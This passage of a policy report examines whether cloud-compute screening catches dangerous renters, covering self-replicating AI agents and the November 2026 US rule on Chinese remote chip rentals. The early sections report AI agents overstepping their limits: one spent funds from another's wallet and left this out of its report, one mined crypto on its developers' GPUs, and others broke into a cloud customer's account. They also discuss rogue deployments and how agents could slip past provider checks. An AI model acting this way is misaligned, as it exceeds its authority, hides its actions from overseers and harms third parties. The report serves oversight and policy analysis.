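| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spends funds without permission | Observed, with test tokens of little value |
| Rents servers without human approval | Reported, on its operator's account |
| Diverts AI chips to its own use | Observed, with chips it already had |
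| Gets into other customers' cloud accounts | Observed in July 2026 |
| Copies itself to new machines | Shown in controlled tests |
| Opens its own account and pays for compute | Shown only in simplified tests |
| Supports itself for months | Conjecture |
| Trains a frontier successor on rented chips | Conjecture |

The best test results come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that AISI published in April 2025. They test parts of self-replication, such as obtaining a model's parameters, buying compute from a cloud provider, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares models on 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time.

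The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This matters for screening because renting is one of the easier steps for them. But AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks and thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. An agent also has to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identity checks, making installations last and realistic security among the main remaining obstacles.

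AISI's list of publications through November 2026 includes no newer RepliBench score for current models, but they would almost certainly score higher. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that frontier agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled evaluations, and that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. In an accident during a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

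The incidents outside such tests involve small sums or somebody else's account. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model needed tokens to run an app on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later. The model was trying to finish its assigned task and did not rent any compute.

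If a report on a small AI news site is right, an AI agent rented servers in May 2026 without anyone approving the expense. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that started five large Amazon servers to scan a hobbyists' network, a job a $10-a-month server could have done. But Amazon's customer was the agent's human operator, who got the bill, and the servers had no AI chips.

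The developers of ROME, an agent that ran on Alibaba's cloud, caught it mining cryptocurrency on their GPUs without being prompted to, according to their account quoted in *AI compromised sandbox to mine crypto without prompting on its own initiative*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. In both cases, a provider checking its records would have found a legitimate customer.

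An agent may be able to get compute without leaving its developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. Those agents would use the company's compute, so they would never appear as a new cloud customer.

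### How much compute would it need?

A copy of Kimi K3 needs 24 H200s, about 3 percent of the capacity that triggers the November 2026 rule. Under the earlier assumptions about running a model, those chips could support roughly a hundred agents at once. A population of agents with 100 such clusters would have 2,400 chips, more than three times the rule's threshold, and would pay $144,000 a day. If it rented each cluster from a different provider, no provider would see anything unusual. The rule would apply only if the agents used a front company from one of the countries it covers.

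A threshold in training FLOP wouldn't catch agents that copy themselves either, because running copies involves no training. Egan and Heim hoped that providers would turn such agents away, but the checks they propose apply only above a frontier-scale threshold, and they leave inference for later work.

Training a successor could take very little compute or an enormous amount. Fine-tuning a large open-weight model might cost $1,000 and would fall below every proposed threshold. Training a new model with 10^26 FLOP would cost $175 million, which agents might conceivably raise through fraud. The FBI says victims reported losing $2.9 billion in 2023 to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents that took 5 percent of that would have $145 million a year, $30 million less than the run would cost.

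A high-threshold check would have a good chance of detecting the order, as it would with a rich cult's. But the order is the most ambitious stage of the scenario. By then the agents would have been committing fraud on a huge scale for more than a year, and the check would have missed everything that led up to the order.

Other records might show the earlier stages. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that AI systems outside human control would leave. They rate the chance of spotting copies spreading across cloud infrastructure as low for outsiders but high for a regulator with access to providers' data. They are more hopeful about monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models, because an agent without its own copy of a model has to send every request to one of them. That would make the model company the better place for a check,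 as with ordinary criminals. As of June, they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods.

A government could instead require every provider to confirm that a real person or company is behind each account, however small. This would be easier than judging what thousands of small customers intend, and it wouldn't depend on a compute threshold. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft covered small accounts too, though it would have verified only foreign customers.

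The agent could still find a human partner. Qu and colleagues expect that the first self-supporting agents may share their income with the people who launch them, which would give those people a reason to open the accounts. The provider would then see a real customer with genuine documents, so the agent could still start, but the police would have someone to question.

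## What screened customers do next

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100e abroad while the practice was legal. Now that their providers need a license, these companies may rent through somebody else, find a provider that ignores American rules, get more chips of their own, or train less. The US rule on remote access is the first large test, but it took effect only weeks ago, on November 19, 2026, so most of the evidence comes from how these companies responded to earlier controls.

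### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing power over chips to regulate compute rental indirectly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center supplying significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something will happen, so a seller can't avoid the license requirement by not asking who will use the compute.

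A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in China. Spring, the Singapore subsidiary through which ByteDance rented from Nscale, therefore counts as Chinese even though it signs its own contracts.

The duty to apply can also arise after the chips are bought. If a data center's chips were bought for Japanese customers and it then starts serving Tencent above the threshold of about 760 H100s, its owner or operator has to apply. Linked sites count together toward the threshold, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' compute separate from other customers'.

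Providers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." That is a serious threat to a neocloud that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a much weaker one to a provider that doesn't plan to grow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide license applications case by case rather than reject them all, so some Chinese customers may respond to screening by letting their provider apply. Officials should learn a good deal about the customer and the chips from an application even if they approve it.

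The bureau considers commercial recommender systems less of a threat, but their exemption depends on what the customer is computing, and providers are bad at checking that. ByteDance, probably the biggest Chinese renter, needs chips both to choose videos for TikTok's users and to train language models, and many chips can do either job.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this license if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle can therefore keep sending chips to its own data centers in Malaysia, but it still needs the other license if the chips are for ByteDance. The Commerce Department can add countries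 to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule refers to data centers "wherever located," but it very probably leaves out those inside the United States. The license applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and in export law an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. A sale of Nvidia chips to a cloud company in Texas is none of these. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that even a sale to a foreign company's American subsidiary is not an export if the subsidiary operates in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, also describes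 the problem as data centers "in third countries." ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia might rent one in Virginia. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this.

The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's legislation-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the House text, covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item, such as a chip in Virginia, over a network from somewhere other than "where the item is physically located." The bill would let the Commerce Department write rules on remote access where the Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but it would not itself forbid any rental.

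The Senate's version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. An earlier House bill did not pass the Senate, but supporters have now found a faster route through the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add three export-control bills to it. They include language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who also sponsors the Senate's version of the act.

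As of December 5, the defense bill had not become law, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. It is unclear whether McCormick's language includes the whole Remote Access Security Act. Faisal describes it as aimed at chips in overseas data centers, so the gap for data centers in the United States could remain.

A new law would also give the November rule a stronger legal basis. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* that export controls grew up to deal with shipments, which leaves the bureau's authority over rental agreements in doubt. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's current statements on the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable."

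### Hiding behind someone else

Chinese customers used intermediaries even when renting was legal. Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection through a third party, and ByteDance used Spring. Neither company necessarily meant to deceive anyone, since companies set up subsidiaries for many reasons, but both examples suggest that a provider may learn little from the name on a contract.

For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how often businesses ask who is behind a company. They posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help to set up a company. International standards required the firms to identify the customer. Of those that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often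 than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

A provider renting out thousands of chips has better reason to ask, because it needs to know that someone will pay for several years. Large amounts of compute are also harder to hide because Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100e over about 1,300 unlinked data centers to keep each one below the threshold. They can probably hide some rentals but not most. Clusters of a few thousand chips, like INF Tech's, are the most likely to escape notice, because an unfamiliar start-up might plausibly want one that size.

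A company can also actually move out of China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A headquarters test might no longer cover such a company, although the bureau also expects sellers to check for indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the founders, staff and investors have all moved, it is debatable whether letting the company rent chips is a failure of the rule.

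### Moving out of reach

The rentals abroad were themselves a response to earlier controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips after 2022, so they rented them in Southeast Asia or bought them from smugglers. Together, these two channels supplied 53 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The earlier controls did not eliminate the demand, which is a reason to doubt that the November rule will.

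However, moving next to a provider outside American influence is harder, because that provider needs a source of chips. Huawei's entire output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, is less than Chinese companies rent abroad, and China's own data centers need those chips too. Most foreign providers with Nvidia chips will need to buy from Nvidia again when they expand or replace those chips.

The exceptions are providers that already have their chips and don't need more. A B200 should work for years, so an owner could keep serving ByteDance and accept the loss of American supplies. Nscale has a strong reason to keep ByteDance, which provided nearly three quarters of its revenue in 2025, but it is seeking a stock market listing in New York and so is badly placed to defy the US government. A private owner with one data center and no American investors has more freedom to do so.

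Displacement to the United States would be unusual in that it would move the customer to where the government can see more. According to Tan, Chinese companies probably already rent some compute there, but most likely prefer other countries for that reason.

### Getting chips of their own

Smugglers could not easily replace the lost rentals. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. To replace a million H100e of rented compute, they would have to smuggle in about another 1.5 times that amount.

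Smuggling is also getting more attention. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. A bill that may be added to the defense package would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Such tracking would help find missing servers, but it would do less to reveal a hidden customer, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

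Legal purchases have also become less promising. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The defense package would block sales of the better Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

Still, each rented chip that a company replaces with a smuggled one leaves the United States worse off. The US government can't switch off a smuggled server in Beijing, the owner can use it with data that Chinese law keeps in the country, and it can pass to the military without any foreign provider noticing.

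### Doing without

Moonshot has already given up at least one cluster, dropping its $150 million deal in Indonesia after the government announced the rule. Citing unnamed sources, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

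If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and if it releases one every year, the average is six months. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would therefore put people who use Moonshot's models, including anyone who downloads them, about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each new release. That is substantial, given that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by somewhere between four and ten months.

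This calculation assumes that each release would be as competitive when it came out as earlier ones were, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips. But the forecast depends on Moonshot losing all its foreign compute, which no government has managed to bring about. The forecast also comes from people whose motives we don't know. A company may exaggerate the harm to win sympathy in Beijing or play it down to reassure investors.

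Other Chinese companies would lose less. DeepSeek trains its models in China, and ByteDance and Alibaba have domestic clusters they could use instead. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about 36 percent of Chinese compute. If companies lost all of these chips and replaced half by other means, their total compute would fall by 18 percent. If they replaced three quarters, it would fall by 9 percent, which a few months of new chip deliveries might make up for.

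### A small agency with a large job

How customers respond depends on how likely they think they are to get caught. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to monitor chips worldwide with a small staff. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the controls on physical chips were already straining the bureau. In 2025, researchers at CNAS reported that the bureau had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries in the new rule.

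Officials had also started late. Stanciuc, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the bureau's enforcement arm began a review in the summer of 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. It was compiling one list of countries with black markets in chips and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The review suggests that enforcement staff did not already have a good picture of the rentals, and that reports from providers would have given them new information.

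The Treasury Department and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the rule that the bureau must enforce. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. Lawyers are already asking how the bureau will add up compute across sites, and the people who have to answer did not draft the rule.

In practice, providers will do much of the work. Suppose a provider would earn $100 million from a forbidden contract and lose $1 billion in future business if the bureau found out. Breaking the rule is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. One officer covering several countries might not raise the chance to 10 percent, but a journalist or an angry employee could. A company that needs Nvidia's chips to survive would lose so much that even a small chance of discovery may deter it.

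### Refusing or watching

Tan raises an argument for letting Chinese customers keep renting from American cloud companies. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers compute, but they have the technical means to do so, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. Intelligence agencies might therefore be able to track Chinese developers' progress by monitoring their cloud use, and they would lose that opportunity with any customer a provider refused.

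Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and there are reasons to doubt that it is very high. The argument works best for clouds in the United States, which Chinese companies seem to avoid and which the November rule does not affect. It works next best for Oracle's data centers in Malaysia, since Oracle is an American company. The US government has much less power to demand records from a Japanese or British provider. A customer can also use confidential computing to hide its data, but not the size of its cluster.

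Even so, the size and timing of a training run would be useful to know, and the government can learn both without reading anyone's data. It could license a large rental on condition that the provider reports chip-hours every month. The customer might accept this because it would keep access to the chips, and officials could still refuse to renew the license if the reports alarmed them.

Watching customers instead of refusing them lets them keep training. If a Chinese model trained in Johor helps the Chinese military, American officials will have watched its development without stopping it. Watching makes sense when early warning would help officials respond, such as by preparing defenses against a model that is good at hacking, but it makes less sense if the main aim is to keep Chinese developers behind. Customers who know they are being watched also have some of the same reasons to leave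 as customers who fear refusal, though those reasons are weaker.

### What refusal costs

The most obvious cost is lost business. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a million H100e bring in about $22 billion a year. At the much lower price that Tencent's contract with Oracle implies if all the chips are Blackwells, they bring in about $6 billion. Providers would not lose all of this revenue, because other customers want chips too. Even Google was renting from SpaceX in 2026. Small providers that built a data center for one Chinese customer would be hurt most.

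Retaliation is the more serious danger because it can hurt industries unrelated to cloud computing. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. According to Tan, China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

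Critics also warn that the checks will push data centers toward Chinese chips. Colocation in Southeast Asia, the market at stake, is expected to expand 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. But China has few chips to spare for export, as Tan acknowledges, so this is a problem for later in the decade. The rule may also strengthen Beijing's already strong determination to make its own chips.

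Tan also argues that Washington can use cloud controls only once, so it should save them for a more dangerous moment. Supporters of the controls reply that the power to restrict the cloud is itself useful in bargaining. The case-by-case licenses weaken Tan's argument, since officials can approve more rentals when relations improve and fewer when they get worse.

### What banks have caught

Banks have screened customers for decades, and their poor record offers a rough idea of what to expect. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (2011) that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 percent of laundered money, and probably around 0.2 percent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU froze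 about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and permanently confiscated about 1.1 percent.

A cloud check that did no better would hardly be worth running. But these rates measure how much money is recovered, not how many suspicious customers banks catch. If a bank closes a launderer's account or scares the launderer away, nobody seizes anything and the rate stays the same.

Money is also far easier to hide than a large cluster. A criminal can split a million dollars among hundreds of accounts without reducing its value, but a developer that splits a training run among hundreds of small clusters loses the fast connections that make the run practical. Few companies supply large clusters, while thousands of banks handle enormous numbers of transactions. The bank figures are therefore a better guide to what would happen with small rentals, where a dangerous customer looks like everyone else.

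The comparison is too favorable to cloud screening in one respect. Most governments follow broadly the same standards against money laundering and help one another with investigations, but China has no reason to help the United States find out what ByteDance is renting.

### When no bad customers turn up

A first year without violations could mean that the rule deterred the actors it targets, that they got their compute elsewhere, or that they weren't renting frontier-scale cloud compute in the first place. Officials need a count from before the rule and several measures from after it to tell these explanations apart.

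| Measure | Customers gave up | Customers went elsewhere | There were none to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals before the rule | Many | Many | None |
| Canceled contracts | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Price of smuggled chips in China | Little change | Rises | No change |
| Time between the customers' new models | Longer | Little change | No change |

The earlier rentals rule out the last column for Chinese technology companies. Many of them were customers, so if they disappeared, they would have stopped renting, moved or hidden. Officials need a better count than newspaper reports can provide, and the bureau's press release for the rule doesn't include an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies were renting. License applications could provide one if the bureau published the totals. An unusually high number of rentals just under the threshold would also suggest that customers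 were adjusting to the rule instead of giving up.

Nobody has found a terrorist group renting a frontier-scale cluster, so a year without a catch under the rule would look the same as the years before it. The rule is more likely to be irrelevant to terrorists than to be deterring them, unless somebody produces evidence of a group that tried to rent and gave up.

Officials also have to know how good the checks are, which they could measure by sending providers invented customers, as Findley and his colleagues did with company-formation firms. If providers caught 90 percent of the test customers, the chance that they had missed three real ones in a row would be one in a thousand, so a year in which they caught nobody would mean that very few had tried. If they caught only 10 percent, they would miss all three 73 percent of the time, and the government would learn very little from a year in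 which they caught nobody.
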